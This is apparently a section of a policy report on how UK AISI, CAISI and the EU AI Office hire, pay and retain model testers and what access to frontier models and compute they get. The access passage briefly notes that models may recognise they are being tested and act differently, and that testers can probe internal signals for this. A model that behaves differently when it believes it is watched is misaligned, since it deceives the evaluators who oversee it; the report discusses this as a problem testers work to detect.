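The UK pays technical staff more without changing the civil service grades by giving each person at UK AISI a "technical allowance" on top of an ordinary civil service base salary. The institute's advert for its misuse red team, which closed on September 30, 2026, listed the full pay scale. The pension figures below apply the advertised rate of 28.97 percent to each base salary.

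| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

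At Level 7, a £70,395 allowance almost doubles the £74,605 base salary, for a total of £145,000. The base is the same as at Level 6, so the entire raise from Level 6 to Level 7 comes from a bigger allowance.

The AI Security Institute pays pension contributions only on base salary, not on the allowance that makes up the rest of the salary. At Level 7 the contribution is £21,613, which brings the package to about £166,600. If it covered the whole salary, the contribution would be about £42,000. The allowance therefore costs the government less than an equal increase in base salary would, and it is worth less to the employee. The pension is still good by private-sector standards, so anyone who compares only salaries will underestimate the offer.

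At $1.33 to the pound, £145,000 is about $193,000, slightly less than CAISI's maximum of $197,200. UK AISI's reputation for paying well is therefore a bit misleading when its salaries are compared with CAISI's in dollars. But AI companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, so the same salary is closer to what rival employers offer in London.

### How public pay compares with private pay

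*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), an article on how well the EU's AI Act handles AI agents, has the most useful direct comparison of pay. It gives base pay for technical roles, mostly senior ones, at public bodies, companies and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The table shows these figures next to the American ones.

| Employer | Who gets this pay | Annual pay before equity | Source |
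|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | senior technical staff | $52,000–109,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| UK AISI | senior technical staff | $126,000–175,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| CAISI | technical staff assessing frontier models | $121,785–197,200 | NIST |
| NIST, special authority | up to 15 experts | up to $292,300 | U.S. Code, Office of Personnel Management |
| METR | technical staff, such as research engineers | $200,000–340,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
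| AI companies' European offices | senior technical staff | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |

The EU AI Office is clearly in the worst position. Its highest salary is less than half of the lowest company figure. It also pays less than UK AISI, which faces similar competition, and Gardhouse and colleagues reasonably treat that as a more serious failure than not matching companies. The real difference is probably somewhat smaller than the difference in base pay, because Commission staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax on their salaries, and many of those who move to Brussels for the job get an expatriation allowance.

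The UK figures look a little low. They fit Levels 5 to 7 of the institute's scale at an exchange rate of about $1.20 to the pound. At $1.33, those levels pay $140,000 to $193,000. That makes the gap with companies smaller, but the company range still starts almost $50,000 higher.

Gardhouse and colleagues based their range for company pay on salaries reported on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi for the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, mainly in London, Dublin and Munich. Employees choose whether to report their pay on these sites, and "senior" can mean different things at different companies. Google and Meta also employ many engineers who have little to do with frontier models. The range is enough to show that companies pay a lot more, but not that a particular tester could earn, for example, $330,000 elsewhere.

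METR recruits in the San Francisco area, so comparing its salaries with those at companies' European offices makes its pay look more competitive than it is. Even so, METR's lowest salary is higher than the most CAISI can normally pay. METR is a nonprofit with a clear public mission and about 30 staff, and it has apparently decided that it needs to pay well above government rates to get good evaluators. This is some of the better evidence that pay matters, because METR could spend the money on other things if its staff would work for less.

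Company pay also usually includes equity (shares or the right to buy them), which the company figures above exclude. Employees normally receive their equity over several years and lose whatever they haven't yet earned if they leave. Its value is uncertain, and staff at a private company may have to wait a long time to sell. But if the company grows quickly, the equity can be worth far more than the salary, and no public body can offer anything like it.

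Equity makes it harder for governments to hire people who work at a frontier company. Someone who leaves gives up future grants and perhaps several years of earlier ones. They may also have to sell the shares they keep, or stay out of decisions about their old employer, because a tester with a large stake in a company has a reason to judge it leniently. CAISI's cyber job, for example, requires new staff to file a confidential financial disclosure report within 30 days of starting and then every year.

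The roles that pay above $724,000 are outliers even among senior staff at rich companies. Most of the people a testing body needs could realistically expect company pay in the ordinary range. A Level 7 employee in London who could earn a $300,000 salary at a company gives up about $107,000 a year, plus equity. That is a lot of money, but some people might reasonably accept the loss for a few years.

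The pay gap is wider for non-technical staff. Gardhouse and colleagues put policy salaries at UK AISI at $49,000 to $74,000 and legal salaries at $58,000 to $101,000, compared with about $199,000 to $290,000 for such roles in the companies' European offices. The lowest company figure is about 2.7 times UK AISI's highest policy salary. For technical staff, the same ratio is only 1.4, or less at the current exchange rate. The UK has chosen to spend its extra money on technical staff, which makes sense for an adviser. A body that has to enforce a law against companies with excellent lawyers might want to divide the money differently.

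### Does pay decide who joins?

A simple explanation for where AI experts work is that they choose the jobs that pay more. Companies pay several times as much as governments, and about 63 percent of new AI PhDs go to companies, while 2 percent go to government. NIST's job notices seem to support this explanation, since they refer to a "severe shortage of candidates" for this kind of work.

Neither piece of evidence is very strong. NIST cites a shortage in the notices because it is using a special authority to skip some normal hiring steps, and agencies need a reason of this kind to use that authority. It used the same wording for the developer job that started at $57,736. The wording shows that officials find these posts hard to fill, but it doesn't explain why. The PhD figures have a similar problem, because they show the jobs people took and not the jobs they could have had. If government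 advertised only a dozen suitable posts in a year, hiring nine new PhDs would be a good result whatever the salary.

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new AI PhDs who went into academia rose from 79 to 145, although companies usually pay much better. Perhaps more graduates chose the freedom to set their own research over higher pay. But industry hired almost the same number each year (280, 278 and 288), so companies may not have had more openings for new PhDs, and the rest may have gone to universities. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing which graduates had offers from both.

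CAISI and UK AISI have almost the same maximum salary in dollars, but UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. This may be partly because companies in London pay less. The main reason, though, is almost certainly that UK AISI has a far bigger budget and can create more posts.

The EU AI Office also suggests that pay alone doesn't determine staffing. It offers the lowest salaries of all, but by late 2025 it had 125 staff, close to its target of 140. That total includes lawyers, economists and policy analysts, so the office may still have been short of people who can test a model. Gardhouse and colleagues think it probably was understaffed. They call pay a major barrier, but they also blame slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities, which higher salaries would not fix.

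Public testing bodies can offer staff more than money. UK AISI's job advert promises early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product pressure, chances to publish and direct influence on government. The advert is meant to attract applicants, but some of what it promises is hard to get elsewhere. Engineers at Anthropic, for example, can study their own company's unreleased models in great depth, but they don't normally get to compare them with OpenAI's. The former company employees at the institute show that some people who could earn more do take the job, though we don't know how many others turned it down.

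These advantages also depend on decisions unrelated to salaries. Early access attracts researchers only while companies keep granting it. Publishing helps researchers who may later want a job at a university or a company, because future employers can see their work. ABC News reports that CAISI, the US center, has stopped publishing its research, which may have made it less attractive to researchers without saving public money.

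A small calculation shows why both sides of this argument can be right. Let *G* be what the public body pays, *C* what a company would pay, and *m* the amount of money that the mission, the access and the career value are worth to a particular person. That person joins if

*G* + *m* > *C*.

Someone who could earn $300,000 a year at a company, ignoring equity, would give up $107,000 a year to work at UK AISI's top salary of $193,000, or $191,000 a year to work at the EU AI Office's top salary of $109,000. They would take either job if the mission were worth more to them than the lost pay. Some people would surely accept the larger cut, but fewer must be willing to do so. People take these jobs because of the mission, but pay affects how many do and how long they can afford to stay.

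The value of *m* also changes over a career. A two-year stay at UK AISI would cost the person in this example about $214,000 in lost salary. If the experience later raised their pay by $20,000 a year, they would need almost 11 years to recover that loss. A young researcher might well think that was worth it, but a 45-year-old with a mortgage and unvested equity probably wouldn't. I expect low pay to leave public bodies with enough enthusiastic junior staff but too few experienced people to lead them, which fits IFP's view that the GS limit does the most harm at senior level.

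Pay is therefore most likely to be decisive for a small number of senior posts, where raising it would also cost the least. Raising everyone's salary would do less for CAISI at the moment, because none of the six teams NIST listed on the center's careers page was hiring on September 30, 2026.

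## Hiring, turnover and leadership

CAISI closed its vacancies less than a year after seeking recruits. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited engineers, AI researchers, and cyber and biosecurity experts to fill in a short form for federal jobs, guest research posts or collaborations through nonprofits. In February 2026, the center advertised for people to assess frontier models. By September 30, NIST had marked all six of the center's teams "not hiring at this time", and a November 19 copy of the careers page showed the same notices.

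NIST gives no reason. Funding seems the most likely one, because CAISI can't fill the 34 posts in its 2027 request until Congress funds them. The center has also lacked a permanent director since July, and an acting director may not want to choose staff for a successor. The one route still open is a research associate position on the Applied Systems team, which studies AI in real workplaces. Candidates apply through a National Academies program with application rounds in February and August.

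### From application to first day

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed up to six stages in hiring for its misuse red team: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioral interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. The technical assessment may be an interview or a take-home coding test, depending on the role, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Policy and operations candidates go through fewer stages and don't have to use the rigid answer format that civil service interviews often require. Not requiring that format probably helps outsiders, who have had no reason to learn it.

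In the US, NIST has filled testing jobs through direct-hire authority, which is why it mentions a severe shortage of candidates in its job notices. The authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans, though it still has to advertise the job. Trump's January 2025 executive order set a target of filling federal jobs in under 80 days. Even if CAISI meets the target, several new models will probably come out between the advert and the tester's first day.

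Gardhouse and colleagues criticized the EU AI Office's slow recruitment. The office has hired technology specialists as contract staff, who can normally stay for six years at most.

The three bodies differ most on nationality. CAISI can employ only US citizens, so it can't hire a Brazilian researcher who has just finished an AI doctorate in California. UK AISI can, because it hires almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsors their visas. Its non-technical staff, including those in policy jobs, must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or permission to live in Britain indefinitely. EU staff normally need citizenship of a member state, although the Commission can make exceptions.

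Security vetting makes the UK less open than its nationality rule suggests. Every recruit must pass a criminal record check and a baseline security check before starting. The misuse red team also strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed vetting, the most thorough clearance, usually requires ten years. The Brazilian researcher could join the institute, but might be at a disadvantage for this team and would have to wait years for access to the most sensitive work.

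A reasonable case for CAISI's stricter rule is that the center works closely with intelligence agencies, and a small team can't easily exclude some of its members from many meetings. But the rule also covers people who check whether a benchmark is statistically sound, work that rarely involves secrets. Deciding job by job, as the UK does, would open the less sensitive posts to the many foreign graduates of American universities.

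CAISI also expects its staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, with exceptions for some kinds of engagement. UK AISI allows hybrid work and has desks in cities such as Edinburgh, Cardiff and Bristol. Secure testing sometimes has to happen in a particular building, but CAISI's rule excludes many American citizens who live elsewhere and don't want to move for a government salary.

Recruits from AI companies often own shares in their old employer. US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, with exceptions for some small holdings and agency waivers. A tester with Anthropic shares might need to avoid more than Anthropic's models, because a damaging report on OpenAI could also raise the value of the shares. Selling the shares removes the conflict, and the tax code lets people who sell for ethics reasons postpone the tax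 on their gains.

UK civil servants must declare shareholdings that their official work could benefit. EU staff may not keep a stake in a company their institution supervises if the stake is large enough to compromise their independence. The EU rule is especially important for the AI Office, because a company facing a fine would have a strong reason to look into the finances of the people who tested its model.

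### CAISI's empty top job

CAISI has gone through two directors since April 2026, if one counts a man who lasted four days.

Collin Burns had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave him the inside knowledge of frontier models that government testers mostly lack. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on April 23 that the Commerce Department had picked Burns and then chosen someone else while he was still onboarding. A department official said it had decided to move in a different direction.

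Transformer reports more bluntly that the White House stepped in and removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says he lost the post because of his ties to the company. The official and reported accounts disagree about who made the decision and why, but they agree on more than it seems, since a new federal employee can easily still be doing paperwork on day four.

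The reported reason is plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Experience at an AI company can't have been the whole problem, because Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, was already one of CAISI's most senior technical people. Still, anyone at Anthropic who was thinking of applying would have learned that a dispute between the company and the government could end their new job within a week. Only a few companies train frontier models, so deterring applicants from one of them could noticeably shrink the pool of experts the government can hire.

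Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, was an experienced manager of government science. He had worked at the Office of Naval Research, run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on July 20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). That was 88 days after the news of his selection, slightly longer than the government's target for filling an ordinary vacancy.

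The department gave no reason for the resignation, according to Quartz (2026), but a Commerce official said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department's April announcement had called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but did not mention a time limit.

Some evidence supports the official account. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became NIST's director on June 30, and had reportedly spent several weeks evaluating candidates for Fall's job by the time Fall resigned. The search must have started almost as soon as Raman arrived. That is consistent with a planned handover, but also with the department having lost patience with Fall, or Fall having privately given notice.

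The resignation also came less than three weeks after the department lifted export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, mentions the controls in the same report but doesn't claim that they caused Fall to leave. CAISI had tested the models but seems to have had little influence on the decision. There is no public evidence that Fall quit over this, though a director might well do so.

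Raman has been acting director of CAISI since July. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but almost 16 weeks later, on November 8, ABC News reported that the center still didn't have one. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST while much of its budget is under threat. An acting director can approve tests and sign documents, but has a harder time promising a developer how CAISI will treat confidential data next year or telling a recruit what the job will be.

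### Who has stayed

Much less is known about the technical staff. ABC News reports that CAISI has had departures, but the number doesn't appear to be public. In the summer, Transformer wrote that the center's technical talent was widely considered some of the strongest in Washington, and gave Christiano as the example.

Christiano has stayed in government while several of his bosses have left. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* introduced a leadership team of seven in 2024, with Elizabeth Kelly as director and Christiano as head of AI safety. He is now also joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. The foundation describes him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI who will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from "all model evaluations".

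The recusal is rightly broad because a verdict on any frontier model affects OpenAI's competitive position. As a result, CAISI keeps Christiano on staff but cannot use him for its main job. According to the Foundation's announcement, his work there included evaluating frontier models. The center is so small that losing even one senior evaluator matters, and it may soon have fewer. The administration also planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

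UK AISI has lost senior people as well. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, though it still uses their favourable quotes to recruit. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy for two years, was due to leave in October 2026 to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, according to its announcement *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

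According to the same announcement, UK AISI grew from dozens to hundreds of staff during those two years. But an institute can grow quickly and still have high turnover. One that hires 100 people and loses 40 grows as much as one that hires 60 and loses none, but its staff have much less experience at the end. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI seems to publish figures on how long its evaluators stay, which would be one of the easiest and most useful things for them to measure.

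### Other routes into government

Direct hiring speeds up an ordinary appointment. Other schemes let specialists work for a government without joining it permanently.

US agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually for up to two years with a possible extension of two more. The person remains employed by the lender, and the agency can pay some or all of the cost. The law doesn't cover loans from ordinary companies, so an agency could borrow a professor who studies jailbreaks but not an engineer at OpenAI or Google. NIST can also bring in guest researchers, and it has special authority to appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules. UK AISI also takes people on secondment (a temporary loan from another employer) and on consulting contracts.

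Larger programs have tried to bring technologists into the whole federal government. The Biden White House reported in July 2024 that its "AI talent surge" had produced more than 200 hires. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management launched the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early-career, for two-year terms. These figures are a poor measure of oversight capacity because most agencies want AI experts to build or buy systems for their own use, such as tools that automate benefit claims, rather than to test frontier models. The figures also don't show how many recruits stayed.

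Governments can easily lose recent hires when their priorities change. Nextgov's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025) reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was recruiting about five people for its AI team in early 2025 until the new administration's layoffs and hiring freeze stopped the process. The agency still classified its chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, as a probationary employee at the time, though she resigned voluntarily. Federal workers on probation have weaker protection against dismissal, so new managers can dismiss recently hired AI experts more easily than other staff for the first year or so.

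### NIST's limit on foreign researchers

Guest posts have let foreign experts work with NIST despite the citizenship rule for staff, but in early 2026 the agency moved to restrict these posts. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that noncitizens would be limited to three years, including time already spent there. Several researchers said that James Kushmerick, who directs NIST's physical measurement laboratory, had confirmed the policy at a meeting on February 4. They had seen nothing in writing, but some had found that NIST's databases listed earlier end dates for their research agreements.

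NIST reportedly planned to start the reviews in late March with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It would review people from "medium-risk" countries in the fall and those from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK last, by the end of the year. Scientists understood that the limit applied even to permanent residents, and they estimated that NIST had several hundred noncitizen researchers. The University of Colorado Boulder and the University of Maryland alone had 33 international students working at NIST, and the policy would also affect 20 postdoctoral researchers and 11 senior scientists from Maryland.

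By February 24, after complaints from scientists and a letter from two members of Congress, senior managers were telling staff that the decisions weren't final. One NIST physicist took this to mean that graduate students, certain countries or certain fields might get exemptions.

The policy affects CAISI mostly indirectly, because the center's employees are already citizens. CAISI can still lose guest researchers, as well as help from NIST's other laboratories if their teams shrink. Maya Miklos, an American graduate student at a joint institute of NIST and the University of Colorado, also expected the policy to make US citizens harder to recruit. That seems likely in AI, where good American candidates will often have foreign colleagues they want to keep working with.

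### The case for short tours

A three-year limit might be about right for a frontier model evaluator, though it is far too short for a doctoral student who needs five or more years to finish. Inside knowledge of the companies goes out of date quickly, so a testing body benefits from a steady supply of new people. Many people who would never leave a company for good might also work for a government for two years, especially if they could go back afterward.

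The costs are easiest to see in one post that a series of people fill. Suppose each person stays for *T* months, needs *L* months to become fully useful, and leaves the post empty for *V* months afterward. The share of time in which the post has a fully useful person in it is

(*T* − *L*) / (*T* + *V*).

The table below sets *V* to 80 days, the federal hiring target, and assumes *L* is four months. It also shows how many people would leave a team of eight each year. A $26 million CAISI could support a team of about that size.

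| Length of stay | Time with a fully useful person in the post | Departures a year from a team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 6.6 |
| 2 years | 75% | 3.6 |
| 4 years | 87% | 1.9 |
| 6 years | 91% | 1.3 |

The four-month figure is a guess. A former company evaluator might need only a few weeks, while a chemist who has never worked with language models could need longer. Under these assumptions, one-year tours are very wasteful, and the team loses about a quarter of its capacity with two-year tours. Keeping people beyond four years adds little by this measure.

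The calculation ignores the loss of institutional memory, which is the main objection to short tours. If everyone leaves after two years, nobody on the team was there for a test run 25 months ago. The scores from that test may no longer matter, since the model is obsolete, but an overseer also needs to remember what the developer promised at the time, which of its explanations turned out to be wrong, and who at the company answers questions candidly. Records can preserve some of this if staff write them and their successors know to look.

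NIST's scientists made a similar complaint about the limit on foreigners. Managers had told them to have a foreign researcher train an American replacement before leaving, and one senior scientist objected that this treated people as interchangeable. A graduate student said that an experiment a noncitizen colleague had built over several years would either sit unused for months after the colleague left or be stripped for parts by the remaining staff. Evaluation software is easier to hand over than laboratory equipment, but a complicated test can also have quirks that only its builder understands.

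Another drawback of two-year terms is that staff soon have to think about their next job, which may be at a company whose models they are testing.

A testing body can use different contracts for different roles. Team leaders and the people who deal with developers could stay for five years or more, while specialists with recent company experience serve shorter terms. For CAISI's six teams, that would mean about a dozen long-term posts. The center would need to offer the people in those posts more job security than it has given its directors.

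## Access to models and computing power

Experienced testers can still miss what a model can do if they have too little access to it. Suppose again that a developer says its new model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a chemical weapon. Five good chemists could spend a month testing that claim on the public chatbot and learn mostly how it refuses, but they might settle the question in a week with a version that doesn't refuse.

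### What each level of access reveals

Anyone can test the public product. If the chemists get it to produce a workable procedure, they have refuted the claim, but they learn little if it refuses, because a model that lacks the knowledge may give the same response as one that withholds it. They are also testing the filters that a company usually puts around its model to scan questions and answers. The company can change these filters overnight or suspend the chemists' accounts. Any problem the chemists find will already be in a product that customers are using.

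Testing an early version of a model gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. But the developer may train the model further or add filters after the testers finish, so the results apply to the released version only if nothing important changed. To check this, testers have to retest the final version or trust the developer's list of changes.

Testers can better measure what a model knows when its safeguards are off. The developer either switches off the filters or supplies a copy that it never trained to refuse. If this copy answers only 5 of 100 difficult chemical synthesis questions correctly, the model probably has little dangerous knowledge to protect. If it answers 70 correctly, the developer's claim that the model is safe depends on the safeguards, and testers also need the protected version to attack. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding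 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with "reduced or removed" safeguards. A model with reduced safeguards may still refuse some questions, and testers can mistake those refusals for a lack of knowledge.

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can show whether a wrong answer came from a lack of knowledge or from a small slip that a second attempt would fix. It can also show that the model recognized it was being tested. If the text doesn't mention a test, the model may still have recognized one, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

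A model's internals are its parameters (the numbers set during training) and the activity they produce while the model runs. Testers with access to them can retrain a copy on a few hundred chemistry examples and see whether a hidden ability appears. They can also look for an internal signal that appears when the model recognizes it is being tested, suppress that signal, and check whether the model behaves differently. Nobody can yet predict a model's behavior from its parameters with much confidence, so Rost is right that access to internals doesn't answer every question. It still lets testers rule out explanations that they couldn't rule out by questioning the model alone.

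This access is also the riskiest to grant. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that it can create new openings for attackers and expose a company's intellectual property. A small public body that stores a frontier model's parameters would need to protect them about as well as the company does.

A developer's records are the main evidence for claims about what it did, such as whether it removed certain papers from the training data, how long its own red team worked, and which internal tests the model failed before the one it passed. The records can't show what the model does when people outside the company use it, and their reliability depends on how well the company kept them.

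Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a tester can remove its safeguards and study its internals without asking permission. CAISI has published work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, as Senator Budd (2026) noted in a letter to two White House officials. The US government can therefore examine some Chinese models more thoroughly than an American model whose developer refuses such access, although DeepSeek's records remain in China.

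### What American companies have agreed to

For closed models, CAISI relies on companies' agreement for any access beyond the public product. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests and did not include all frontier developers.

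On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that closed some of that second gap. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterward and joint research. They also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI.

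By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since August 2024, a respectable pace for such a small center. But the total seems to include assessments done after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests may be much lower.

NIST did not say how many days of access CAISI gets, whether it can see a model's full reasoning or internals, or whether it can inspect company records. These details determine which claims CAISI can check. Both two days and two months with a model would count as pre-deployment access.

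The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On May 11, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. NIST had also sent the text out in an email bulletin, so the removal didn't make it secret. There is also no sign that the removal ended the agreements, and Transformer reported in the summer that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

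In September, Trump asked leading companies to practice "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. A promise of self-policing does not give testers access to models or computing power. As of November 8, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies were policing themselves, according to ABC News.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Its section on frontier models does three main things.

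It orders a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead this work and consult NIST through the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

It also orders a voluntary framework for early access. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can also help choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that offered only three days would still meet the order's terms. Some industry officials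 had pushed for 14 days when the draft still allowed 90, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Finally, the order states that nothing in this section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

Keeping the benchmark classified prevents developers from training models on its questions and avoids publishing a set of useful attack problems. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no technically qualified outsider to catch errors. The NSA probably knows more about cyberattacks than any outsider would, but getting a language model's best performance is a different skill, and the agency could misjudge how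 to do it.

The order's focus on cyber abilities leaves out much of what CAISI tests. The order would give the government no special access to a model that was excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service says the order relies on existing appropriations and does not settle who will do some of the technical work or with what resources.

In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that a White House official said the voluntary testing framework was finished by its August deadline and that talks on next steps had begun. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published it. The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A government can still download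 and test these models without an agreement, but only after their release.

Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. Just Security says its main flaw is that it can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Both can be partly right. After the government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, a developer might reasonably fear the consequences of refusing a test. But the power to block a model doesn't give testers a right to see its reasoning or training records, so the government could stop a release without being able to find out whether it needed to.

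### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives its enforcer legal rights of access that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models). For these evaluations, the Commission can request source code and access to the model through a software interface or other technical means.

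That wording seems broad enough to cover a version of the model with its safeguards off, and perhaps the model's internals, but a company could dispute how much access an investigation requires. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Commission can impose penalties. Its officers can't use physical coercion, such as forcing open a door, without the help of national authorities, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain.

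The Act also requires developers to disclose some information without being asked. They must notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk, and report serious incidents. The 24 developers that have signed the code of practice also submit a general safety framework and a report on each model's evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has not.

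Developers must submit the model report by the time the model reaches the market, but those acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, so the AI Office could receive it three weeks after launch. By then CAISI, which has no power to compel developers, might already have finished testing the model. The EU AI Act does not require official approval before release, so the powers it grants suit investigations better than pre-deployment testing.

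The code also lets developers choose evaluation methods they consider "appropriate", as long as they justify the choice. This may make the reports hard to compare, and a company can report a low score partly because it picked an easy test or gave the model too little time. The office needs people who can spot this in a report, so it knows when to ask for the model itself.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages over about three years. Comparing it with the American agreements therefore partly means comparing powers written into law with an established practice.

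### What UK AISI gets by consent

UK AISI can test public products and download open models like anyone else. It needs a company's consent to access early versions of a model, versions without safeguards, a model's full reasoning, a closed model's internals, or the company's records.

Companies have often agreed to give government institutes access to their models. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, so one institute's access can sometimes help the other.

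Testers may get better information with a company's consent than through a legal demand. An engineer who wants a bug fixed will explain a strange log entry and suggest where else to look, while a company lawyer answering a formal request will probably provide only what it covers. But consent is least reliable when a test could do the company most harm, for example by delaying a launch that a competitor is about to match. UK AISI can complain publicly if a company cuts its access, but it might then get even less access next time.

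### How the computing budget changes the result

Even testers with the right version of a model can underestimate its abilities by stopping a test too early. AI agents work through a task in steps, and every step uses tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. Testers normally set a maximum number of tokens for each task. An agent that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was about to succeed.

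AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured what happens when testers raise this limit on cyber tasks. It used the "80 percent time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Depending on the budget, a minister could conclude that the same models can do a morning's work or nearly two days' work.

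Low token limits affect the longest tasks most, because those tasks need the most tokens. One of UK AISI's simulated networks takes a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens. These long tasks also most resemble a serious attack. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit hides part of the progress between generations. Over the past year, the trend in cyber abilities was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

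More computing power doesn't improve models' results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a piece of code and seeing whether it crashes. Testing medical advice may therefore require far less computing power than testing hacking ability, though it may require more doctors.

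Testers can spend a budget on one long attempt or many short ones. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of solving a task in a single short attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

With enough machines, testers can run all 20 attempts at once, but they can't split one long attempt across machines because each step depends on the one before. If a problem takes the model three days of continuous work, a tester with two days of access won't see it solved, however many machines are available. Short access can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, just as a small budget can.

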